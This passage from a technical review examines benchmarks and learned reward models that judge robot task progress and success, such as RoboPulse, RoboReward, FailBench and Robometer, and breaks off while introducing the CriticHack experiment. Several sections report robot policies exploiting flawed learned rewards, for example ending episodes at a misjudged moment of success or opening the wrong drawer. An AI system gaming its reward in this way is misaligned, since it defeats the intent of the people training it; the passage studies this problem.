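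The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks, but they used the same types of robot and labelling method. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the labels work. A further test used 587 pictures of people's hands, with demonstrations taken from different performances of the same tasks. The model's training carried over to these pictures better when the demonstrations were images than when they were text. Given images, ProgressLM-3B had the lowest error of any model and a rank correlation of 89. Given text, its rank correlation was only 46, while the untrained Qwen3-VL-32B reached 78.

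Progress-Bench covers tasks with clear, steady progress, and its unanswerable items show the wrong object, not a failed attempt. So a model could do well on the benchmark and still give a block beside the bowl the same score as a block inside it.

### Two states and a direction

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboPulse, a set of 1,800 pairs of states from 816 tasks. The pairs come from recordings of human-controlled robots, simulated robots, handheld grippers and people's hands. The model gets the instruction and images of the two states, often from several cameras. In many cases it also gets pictures of the start and the finished task. It must answer "progress" or "regression".

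Annotators divided the recordings into phases and kept only those with steady progress. The states of a run are numbered from 0 to M, and state i has the progress value Φ = i/M. Since these values only rise during a run, a regression in RoboPulse is a pair of states in reverse order rather than a mistake by the robot. As with shuffled frames, a model can therefore order the pairs correctly by identifying which picture usually comes later.

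The benchmark sorts pairs by their "hop", a relative measure of the change:

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for progress

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for regression

A hop is small up to a third in absolute value, medium up to two thirds, and large above that. Suppose a robot is pushing a peg into a hole, with progress at 0.6 in the first state and 0.7 in the second. The hop is the 0.1 gained divided by the 0.4 remaining, or 0.25, so it counts as small and the right answer is "progress". The pictures could still mislead a model, because less of the peg is visible as it goes deeper. Ji and colleagues show two real pairs in which CLIP and a general VLM could pick the wrong direction because the most obvious visual change had little to do with the task.

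The next table gives the share of correct answers. A coin toss would get 0.50.

| Scorer | Small hop | Medium hop | Large hop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, similarity to the instruction | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| CLIP, similarity to the goal picture | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
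| GVL | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VLAC, a trained reward model | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Robo-Dopamine, a trained reward model | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

General VLMs were close to guessing on small hops and improved as the hops grew, but GPT-5.2 still got 38% of the large ones wrong. Robo-Dopamine's score of 0.80 shows that the pictures usually contain enough information to judge even a small difference.

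The size classes are an imperfect guide to how much has visibly changed. A step from 0.92 to 0.95 has a hop of 0.375, which is medium, but the same two pictures in reverse order have a hop of −0.03, which is small. Near the end of a task, a medium or large hop may be a movement of a few millimetres.

A score near 0.50 also doesn't prove that a model can't see the difference, because a model that always answered "progress" would get the same score. *EgoTSR++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by presenting every pair in both orders. A model that always picks the second picture gets 100% in one order and 0% in the other, while a model that guesses gets about 50% in both. The paper reports large gaps between the two orders in representative VLMs, so some of the errors on RoboPulse may come from a tendency to answer "progress".

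The form of the question may also matter. GVL, which the paper lists among the trained reward models although it needs no training, prompts for a percentage for each of the two states. It did better than the general VLMs that had to name the direction outright. RoboReward, which grades attempts on a coarse scale from 1 to 5, scored only 0.20, presumably because two states with the same grade count as an error.

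### How far resemblance to the goal goes

CLIP's similarity to the goal picture gave the right answer for 59% of the pairs, so resemblance alone is usually not enough. The larger CLIP model scored about 0.80 on medium and large hops in LIBERO's clean simulated scenes, but only 0.54 on large hops in videos of human hands. A high score on LIBERO pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model reads the task state.

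Similarity to the written instruction was sometimes a worse guide to progress than chance. On LIBERO's large hops, the same CLIP model was right only 24% of the time, so its score usually moved in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that the arm covers the objects named in the instruction as it works on them.

Ji and colleagues explain why resemblance to a single goal picture can't, in general, measure progress. Two finished scenes can satisfy the same conditions but look different, for example if the robot holds the object from another side. Both should get the same progress score, but their similarities to the goal picture usually differ.

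CLIP is a crude test of resemblance, however, because it reduces each picture to a single embedding. A trained model can compare the same pictures in more detail. The Robo-Dopamine model (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) receives pictures of the start and the goal along with the two states. *RoboValue* (2026), a later benchmark, found that Robo-Dopamine distinguished outcomes well but responded only weakly to the instruction, which suggests that the model relies more on the demonstrated goal. Its 83% on RoboPulse may therefore include many pairs that it solved by comparing the states with the goal picture in more detail than CLIP does. Giving the model a goal picture that contradicts the instruction, or one that shows a different but equally valid result, could test this.

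Robo-Dopamine also had an advantage in training, because it learned to predict hops from 35 million examples using the formula that RoboPulse later adopted. The two papers share several authors. The size of Robo-Dopamine's lead is also uncertain, because its score for small hops in simulation is 0.89 in the main table but between 0.98 and 1.00 in the appendix for the three datasets involved.

### When two pictures are not enough

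Judgements about pairs of frames must add up to form a consistent progress curve. If a model estimates a gain of 0.3 from A to B and 0.3 from B to C, but only 0.4 from A to C, the total depends on how many frames it compares. Robo-Dopamine can avoid this by comparing every frame with the first one, which gives each frame a single score. Differences between such scores always add up, even if the scores track elapsed time rather than progress.

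Some tasks also can't be judged from two pictures. If a robot has to press a button twice, the scene may look the same before and after the first press. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026), which presents version 1.5 of PRM-as-a-Judge, examines this problem with RoboPulse++, a new benchmark of 700 runs, many with failures. People watched each run in full and marked progress as rising or falling in 2,244 intervals.

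Overall, Robo-Dopamine judged the direction of progress correctly 84% of the time, compared with 80% for Robometer, which processes a sequence of frames. On cases that depend on earlier events, such as a robot undoing a subgoal it had completed, Robometer was right 94% of the time and Robo-Dopamine 75%. Most of that difference came from cases where progress fell, which Robometer judged correctly 90% of the time and Robo-Dopamine 41%. This fits the idea that a model can recognise lost progress only if its input shows what the robot had achieved. But the two models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the longer input. Among general VLMs, using a sequence instead of pairs improved overall accuracy for two and reduced it for two.

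*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) adds the history of the run to the model's input and also changes the labels. If a state in a successful run has progress g, a matching state that makes the attempt invalid gets −g. For example, an arm that reaches the bowl with the block might get 0.67, and an arm in the same position with an empty gripper −0.67. The arm's position no longer determines the label, so the model has to learn to detect whether the gripper holds the block.

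## Grading how an attempt ended: RoboReward and FailBench

A model that tracks progress should also be able to detect whether the task is done once the robot has stopped. If it mistakes a closed drawer for an open one at the end of a video, it is unlikely to detect when the drawer was half open. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models judge endings, one using grades from 1 to 5 and the other using yes-or-no answers.

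### Five grades and two ways to make a failure

*RoboReward* presents a dataset, a benchmark and two trained reward models, all of which use the same scale to score the final state of an attempt.

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the task |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
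| 5 | All requirements met |

A requirement is major if it concerns which object the robot should handle or where that object should end up relative to another. A block beside the bowl therefore gets at most a 3, while one in the bowl at the wrong angle gets a 4.

Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so the researchers had to find or make failures. They took successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment and gave them all a 5. They added attempts from RoboArena, where evaluators run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100, and converted these scores to the five grades. They then made more failures from the successful demonstrations in two ways.

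The first way is to keep the video and change the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that the robot's actions would fulfil to different degrees. A smaller language model writes one instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the set. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot, an instruction to clean the pot gets a 1. An instruction to put the pepper on a shelf gets partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper. The second way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short at an early, middle or late point.

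Swapped instructions are a useful control for a reward model because the same video gets different grades under different instructions. A model that relies only on smooth motion or elapsed time can't get them all right. Cut videos are a weaker control because later cuts generally earn higher grades, which a model could partly predict from elapsed time alone.

The dataset has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 are for training and 2,831 form the benchmark, RoboRewardBench. One person checked each benchmark example and could accept or reject the proposed grade, but also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which may have made agreement more likely. Removing the rejected examples probably also removed some of the ambiguous endings.

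### Who grades well

The researchers tested 22 VLMs, including their own two, and measured the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted grade − true grade|

If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. So would a perfect end-state detector that gave every success a 5 and everything else a 1. This measure therefore rewards correct partial credit, unlike the gap in final scores.

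| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the base of RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B was the most accurate, with GPT-5 mini close behind. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped write and check the constructed failures. But that can't fully explain its accuracy, since it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people set the grades.

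The overall figure is an average over 23 subsets of the benchmark. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes but counts as only one subset, so the natural failures have little influence on the ranking. Results varied widely between subsets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set where two arms reach for and unfold a towel.

General models have since caught up. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.66 for GPT-5.5, or 0.63 with more reasoning. The paper's own prompting method also reached 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra. These are small gains over the best result from January. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, since two careful people could disagree about whether an ending deserves a 3 or a 4.

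The mistakes that *RoboReward* describes in detail come from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google trained on robot data. The model gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to the side and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but left it hanging in the air above the towel.

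The researchers then asked the model to describe the three videos. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But it reported that the fingers had closed around the handle of the shut drawer and pulled, and that the monkey was lying on the towel. For the drawer that did open, its description stopped with the gripper in front of the handle. Its descriptions of the two false successes read like accounts of how such a task usually goes, much like the invented steps that Schroeder and colleagues found in GVL's descriptions.

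### Graded and binary rewards in training

RoboReward uses five grades instead of a yes or no because of an experiment on three simulated tasks from Robomimic, a standard robot-arm benchmark. The experiment compared three types of reward, each predicted by a VLM trained to judge a video of the whole episode: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five steps. Reinforcement learning then used the predicted rewards to improve a policy already trained on demonstrations.

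Policies trained on either kind of learned progress reward improved almost as fast as a policy trained on the simulator's true reward. Policies trained on the learned binary reward improved much more slowly. The true reward was also binary, so a yes or no was enough to learn from as long as it was correct. The researchers conclude that a useful progress reward is easier for a model to learn than a useful success reward. This may be because a typical mistake in a progress reward is smaller. An error of one grade shifts the reward by a quarter of its range, whereas a wrong yes or no reverses it.

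A second experiment tested whether more accurate grades lead to better policies. The researchers saved the reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out episodes, and trained policies with each version. Accuracy and policy performance correlated at 0.83. This supports measuring reward models offline, but the conditions were favourable because the episodes used to measure accuracy came from the same simulated tasks that the policies had to learn. The result doesn't establish that a rank on RoboRewardBench predicts success on a new robot.

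A small test used a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward models. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Move monkey to towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, grade from 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, grade from 1 to 5 | 10% | 45% |

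The order matches the benchmark's, though two reward models are too few to establish a pattern. A correct binary reward again did best. The experiments therefore support using grades rather than yes-or-no answers when the judge makes mistakes, but not when it is reliable.

These results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' argument that credit for unfinished tasks harms learning. Much of the difference comes from when the agent gets its reward. Their agents collected reward at every step. A single grade at the end of the episode removes the incentive to linger in an overrated state, because a robot gets no more for hovering over the towel for a minute than for a second.

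However, even accurate grades can make a policy settle for a near miss. Suppose a robot can reliably set the block down beside the bowl, for a grade of 3. It can also try to drop the block into the bowl, which earns a 5 with probability q and a 1 otherwise. The average grade for trying is

5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

This exceeds 3 only if the robot succeeds more than half the time. Under a binary reward, trying is better at any q above zero. The policies in the Robomimic experiment evidently didn't get stuck this way, perhaps because they started from demonstrations and already succeeded some of the time. If a policy does get stuck, a larger gap between grades 3 and 5 would lower the threshold.

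Giving a single verdict per episode does not protect against wrong verdicts either. In the policy experiments of *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the VLM gave its reward only at the end of each episode, and it often accepted the moment of picking up an object as success. A policy can learn to end its episodes at that moment. To address this, the researchers use a few demonstrations to search for a better-worded instruction. The search gives 100 times as much weight to rejecting unfinished attempts as to recognising finished ones. This weighting can lead to a prompt under which the VLM always answers no, so the researchers run the search several times from different starting points.

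### A yes or no on 2,197 attempts

Most of the failures in RoboRewardBench come from its own construction process. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) instead collects 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. About three quarters of its 1,176 failures happened naturally as a policy or a person attempted the task. The rest are staged mistakes or successes altered afterwards, except for those from one source that doesn't document how its labels were produced.

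The only question is whether the attempt succeeded. The researchers measure balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of failures correctly rejected + share of successes correctly accepted)

A coin toss gets a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and so does a detector that always gives the same answer. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to analyse robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On 60 balanced clips from the same source, it classified all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

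Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 13 detectors, with an average of 0.77 across sources, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, followed with 0.75, and GPT-4o and the reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL both got 0.69. All five purpose-built detectors did worse than these four models, and slightly worse than the general models their developers had trained them from.

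| Purpose-built detector | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Navasardyan and colleagues ran each pair with the same prompt and settings, so the extra training probably caused the difference. The clearest example is Guardian, which beat its base model on the two sources its own developers had published but averaged 0.596 on the other eleven, against the base model's 0.639.

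RoboReward 8B's result is harder to reconcile with its first place on RoboRewardBench. FailBench includes 100 clips from that benchmark, half of them successes and half failures with a grade of 2 or 3. On these clips, RoboReward 8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, the same as its base model, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.86. On the full RoboRewardBench, RoboReward 8B had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.665, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash ranked twelfth, at 0.917.

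The extra training may have taught RoboReward 8B how to use the five grades more than how to recognise a finished task. A model that consistently gives partial attempts a 1 has a large error but still separates them from successes. However, the sample is small, and the cut-off used to turn grades into verdicts can favour one model over another. The cut-off would matter less for sorting data, where only the order counts. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of their test attempts that RoboReward scored highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% in a random selection.

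### Object motion and contact

The detectors did best when an object visibly ended up somewhere else. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.95 on RoboFAC's real-robot clips, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on a bin-to-bin picking task. No detector exceeded 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, the hardest source, in which a robot grasps, twists and inserts parts on an assembly board. Success there can depend on whether a part is fully seated.

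Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors do well when coarse motion shows whether an attempt succeeded, but perform close to chance when the outcome depends on contact. This is plausible, but the sources also differ in their robots, cameras and tasks. The researchers did not label each attempt by the kind of evidence needed to judge it, and they describe their inspection of individual errors as informal.

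In many of those errors, the model graded an uncertain outcome as a success. Gemma's reasoning about one failed stacking attempt ends, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another video, an apple falls out of the gripper on the way to a bowl and never reappears, yet the model's output described it as clearly visible in the bowl. The model also graded a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. More reasoning does not appear to fix this, as the model's reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for correct ones.

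Memmel and colleagues found the same bias in a more extreme form. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a short program that used the amount of change between frames as the reward, so the score followed motion regardless of what happened to the shirt. In their method, D&A, a model first describes the video without being given the task. A second step defines success and compares the description with that definition. In a test where a robot had to press the enter key, D&A gave a low score to an attempt that stopped just short of pressing it, while RoboReward scored the attempt as a success.

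Removing the rest of the picture may help when the deciding detail is small. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this by giving a model the task and four frames and asking it to draw a box around the region needed to judge the outcome. They cropped the videos from fixed cameras to that box and ran the detector as before. When Gemini 3 Flash both drew the boxes and served as the detector, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

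The gain was nearly 11 points on one simulated source with a wide view of the workspace, but two sources lost more than 4 points. When Gemma judged the videos using Gemini's boxes, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop reduced the benefit. This suggests that cropping helps by removing distractions, not by adding detail. That would explain why it raised the score on the assembly clips only from 0.567 to 0.591, since removing distractions does not make it clearer whether two parts touch.

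The FailBench models are no longer the strongest available. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested newer ones. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92% to 93% balanced accuracy on recordings of the low-cost SO-101 arm, but only 74% to 79% on attempts from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera. The models received only four frames per attempt, so they may have missed brief events.

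Chen's own detector, which he trained on robot data including SO-101 recordings, fell from 95% to 78%, slightly below the 79% of the model it started from. The general models lost about as much without such training, so narrow training isn't the only cause of the loss on unfamiliar robots. The second set may be harder, or its labels may be less reliable.

Chen's results also show that judging how an attempt ended takes more than seeing its final frames. On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time when given ten frames from the attempt, but only 78% of the time when given just the final frames. Earlier frames can matter because, for instance, whether a robot has moved the right cup can depend on where the cups stood at the beginning.

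### Attempts that end well but go badly

Some failures are not visible in the final state. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy) describes a robot that had to lift the lid off a bowl and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl on the way. Under RoboReward's rubric, the judge must consider only the final state, so this attempt could earn a 5 if the bowl ends up undisturbed.

The paper tests three reward models that score every frame: ReWiND, which learns from expert runs and altered versions of them; GVL with GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine. All three gave the lid attempt high scores. In another video, a robot spilled some nuts beside the plate while pouring them from a cup, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. The researchers conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress that usually accompany success and too little to what goes wrong.

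To measure this, they paired RoboArena attempts at the same task from similar starting positions and checked how often a model ranked the two in the same order as the human evaluator. The three models agreed with the evaluator on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

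Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers scored each attempt by adding up the rewards of all its frames. As in the block-and-bowl example, this sum can give a near miss the same score as a success, and it also favours longer videos. Comparing final or average scores instead would show how much of the result depends on this choice.

The researchers then added examples of real failures to GVL's prompt. Written summaries of earlier failures at the task hardly helped. Adding videos of those failures improved the ranking by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures tend to be obvious, such as a missed grasp. For pouring and tool use, agreement rose by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt.

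No human had labelled those moments. The researchers queried GVL ten times for each pair of attempts and kept a set of rewards that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. In one test with these rewards as examples, GVL's score dropped sharply when the robot let a wiper fall. The score had not dropped sharply without them.

These gains show that a general model can use examples of natural failures, but the examples came from the same tasks the model was tested on. The gains also don't isolate the effect of the failures, since Ma and colleagues found that successful demonstrations in the prompt improve GVL's scores too.

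*Position* considers the objection that cameras miss important signals, such as force and touch, and replies that people judged these attempts accurately without them. That answers the objection for spilled nuts and a lid that hits a bowl. It is less convincing for the assembly tasks in FailBench, where a part may look seated when it is not. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but none of the detectors received those recordings.

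### Constructed and natural near misses

Constructed failures are easy to produce and cover many robots, so it matters whether they can replace natural ones. *RoboReward* tests this directly with its smaller model. The table gives the model's mean absolute error after training on different data.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without cut videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
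| Without cut videos and swapped instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The constructed failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no real difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. The researchers take this as evidence that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, are too narrow to train a general reward model.

The large numbers could also come from a shortcut. Without constructed failures, every training video from outside RoboArena has a grade of 5, so a model can learn to give a 5 to any video that doesn't look like RoboArena. It would then be wrong about every constructed failure in the benchmark. The untrained base model had an overall error of 1.032, so this training made it worse, as one would expect if it learned the shortcut.

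The constructed training failures remove the shortcut, but they also resemble the test failures because the same process made both. All three versions also trained on RoboArena, so the experiment can't show how a model that had learned only from constructed failures would do on natural ones. Training a version without RoboArena would test this.

When the instruction is swapped, the video shows a robot moving like an expert, and the attempt counts as a failure because the words don't match the scene. This tests whether the model takes the instruction into account, but the video contains no slipping grasp or jammed part. When an expert video is cut short, it often ends with the arm in mid-movement. A model could therefore learn to treat an arm at rest as a sign of success, and would misjudge a robot that misses the bowl and then withdraws. Chen, who also trained on cut videos and mismatched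 instructions, adds that such failure labels can be wrong, because a shortened attempt may still fulfil a short instruction.

On FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash's published scores average about 0.83 across the two sources with constructed failures and 0.74 across the eight with natural ones. Gemma-4-31B had a smaller gap in the same direction, but GPT-4o did slightly worse on the constructed failures. The sources differ in too many other ways for these averages to show how the type of failure affects scores.

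Two of the sources are easier to compare because each consists of 50 successes and 50 partial completions. The partial completions from RoboRewardBench have a grade of 2 or 3. Those from RoboArena are natural failures that reached about a quarter or half of the task, and each has a matching success from the same scene. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest detector in the benchmark, scored 0.86 on the RoboRewardBench set and 0.72 on the RoboArena set. It misjudged more than a quarter of the RoboArena clips, even though the robots in the failed attempts had completed about half the task at most. These figures are rough because the sets are small. Gemma's score on the RoboArena clips was 0.70 in one run and 0.80 in another with different settings.

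## Ranking whole attempts and training policies on the result: Robometer and CriticHack

Most recordings of failed attempts come without grades, so a progress model can't learn from them in the usual way. Robometer, a trained reward model, learns from them by comparing whole attempts. It ranks recorded attempts better than earlier models, but in an experiment called CriticHack, robots trained on its scores opened the wrong drawer more often.

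### Why time labels only suit good runs

The t/T labels are roughly right for expert trajectories, but they also give the last frame of a failed attempt a 1. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that these labels cannot mark motion that has no effect or an achievement that the robot later loses. *Event2Reward* (2026) points out that progress can stall or regress while a policy explores.

Even expert recordings need correction, because people who steer robots often stop recording a few seconds after the task is done. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source, marked when the task was complete, and chose a cutoff after which every frame counts as 100% complete. The cutoff was usually at 80% to 95% of the recording. If a source's endings varied too much, they used it only for comparisons.

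Time labels also give the same state different values. If two people grasp the block after three seconds, but one finishes after six seconds and the other after ten, the grasp gets labels of 0.5 and 0.3. Robometer allows for this by spreading its prediction over ten progress levels and reporting the average, which here would be about 0.4.

### Three outputs

Robometer bases each frame's progress score and probability of success only on the instruction and the frames so far. For a pair of videos, it also returns the probability that the first attempt fulfils the instruction better. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

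L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

The preference error is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the better attempt. The error is 0.22 when the model assigns 80% to the better attempt and 1.61 when it assigns 80% to the worse one.

In normal use, Robometer scores a single video. The comparisons affect this score only indirectly, through the underlying model that all three outputs share. When a failed attempt has no grade, the progress output has no target value for it during training. The model learns only that the attempt is worse than another one.

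The standard version, which sees both videos together, had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 on new scenes. A version that scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula had a tau of 0.33.

### Three sources of comparisons

Some pairs show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. The better one may be an expert demonstration or the attempt that a human evaluator gave more partial credit. About 140,000 of the 1.06 million training recordings come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and half of those recordings are from FailSafe, a simulated dataset. The survey warns that a model trained on perturbed runs like FailSafe's can learn to recognise artefacts of the perturbation instead of the failure.

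Other pairs combine videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them. The video that doesn't match the instruction loses the comparison, and its progress label is 0 throughout, however well the robot performs. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so the model can't use the background to tell which one matches.

The third source is rewound video, a technique from *ReWiND*. In the standard example, a robot picks up a cup, and if the video runs backwards from the moment it grabs the cup, the robot seems to have tried to grasp it and dropped it. For Robometer, a rewound clip might show frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, with labels that rise and then fall, and the original clip ranks above it.

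*ReWiND* acknowledges that some rewound sequences are physically implausible. A real cup falls when the gripper loses it, but in the rewound video the gripper lowers it gently to the table. A model could learn to recognise a robot retracing its path and still fail to recognise a dropped cup.

A model could also learn that longer videos are worse, because failed attempts often run until time is up. Robometer therefore receives eight frames from every video in a training pair, spread evenly between a random start and a random end. When it scores a robot at work, it again gets a fixed number of frames, always including the first and the current one, so it can't estimate progress by counting frames. Some information about duration remains, because the robot moves further between frames in a longer clip.

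### How well it ranks new attempts

The researchers tested Robometer on their own recordings from three universities. The paper reports 976 recordings in its main text but 571 in its appendix. The recordings cover six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six do not appear in the training data. VOC, here in its Pearson form, measures whether scores rise through successful attempts. Kendall's tau measures whether final scores put failed, suboptimal and successful attempts in the right order.

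| Model | VOC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Robometer led on both measures, but some of its rivals were at a disadvantage. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal image it normally receives. RoboReward has only five grades, so attempts of different quality can tie, which lowers tau. When Robometer and the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward were trained on the same data, their tau values differed by only 0.05.

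In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report an average gain of 14% in rank correlation and a relative gain of 32% in telling successful from suboptimal attempts. They don't show the calculation. Robometer's tau is 0.66 in the text, 32% above RoboReward's 0.50, but 0.64 in the table, which is only 28% above. The table's value is also 0.14 higher than RoboReward's, so both reported gains may describe the same comparison.

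### Similar VOC, different ranking

VOC predicts ranking poorly. TOPReward has nearly twice GVL's VOC but a lower tau, and ReWiND has a fairly good VOC but a tau close to zero. The clearest evidence comes from versions of Robometer that differ only in their training.

| Version of Robometer | VOC | Kendall's tau | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
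| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full training | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full training without rewound video | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Full training without wrong instructions | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Full training without better and worse attempts | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The version trained only on progress labels has almost the same VOC as the full model but less than half its tau. Its final scores for successes and failures differ by only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect this from a model that has learned how a typical run unfolds but whose scores depend little on whether the robot succeeds. In the appendix, this version's average VOC is lower, at 0.81, because it did badly on one of the six robots. On the other five, its VOC was between 0.89 and 0.96.

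On RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures, the model with the higher VOC had the lower tau. A general VLM fine-tuned on this dataset had a VOC of 0.73 but could barely rank attempts, with a tau of 0.10. Robometer, without that fine-tuning, had a VOC of 0.65 and a tau of 0.44.

Removing rewound video hurt more than removing the pairs of better and worse attempts. One likely reason is that rewound clips have falling progress labels, so they train the progress score directly, whereas most real failures affect it only through the comparisons. The result does not show that the model detects real setbacks, because tau depends only on final scores.

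### Flagging a failure while the robot works

Robometer also uses progress scores to detect failures. It flags a failure when the correlation between time and the last few scores, usually five, falls below −0.5. For example, if the robot drops something and the last five scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the correlation is −0.53, which is below the threshold.

The same rule can detect a stall. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.60 have a correlation with time of −0.58, because correlation ignores the size of a change. A slight wobble can therefore set off the alarm as easily as a large drop, even when a robot is only pausing during a good run.

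The researchers tested this on 70 failures and 30 successes from seven tasks. Robometer correctly identified 77% of failures and 70% of successes, averaged over the tasks, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.74. RoboReward 4B reached 0.66, GPT-5 mini 0.60 and VLAC 0.53.

The paper instead reports F1 scores of 0.81 for Robometer and 0.16 for VLAC, but they are not comparable. VLAC detected 95% of the failures, so its F1 for detecting failures should be around 0.8. The reported 0.16 is consistent with its F1 for recognising successes. Labelling every attempt a failure would give an F1 of about 0.82 for detecting failures, slightly higher than Robometer's.

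### Training a robot on the scores

Robometer also trained a real robot arm to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table. The reward at each step was the predicted progress minus 1. A state with predicted progress of 0.9 therefore still gave a reward of −0.1 per step, which discouraged the robot from staying there. The attempt ended when the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.6.

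After about 45 minutes, the success rate rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm moved the wrong object. During training it reported 45 false successes and 6 real ones, while Robometer reported 18 real ones and no false ones. In simulation, the versions of Robometer that ranked attempts better also trained policies faster on closing a drawer and closing a microwave.

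These results suggest that a reward model that ranks attempts well is also good for training policies. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) tested this by measuring more than the success rate. In its simulation, a robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

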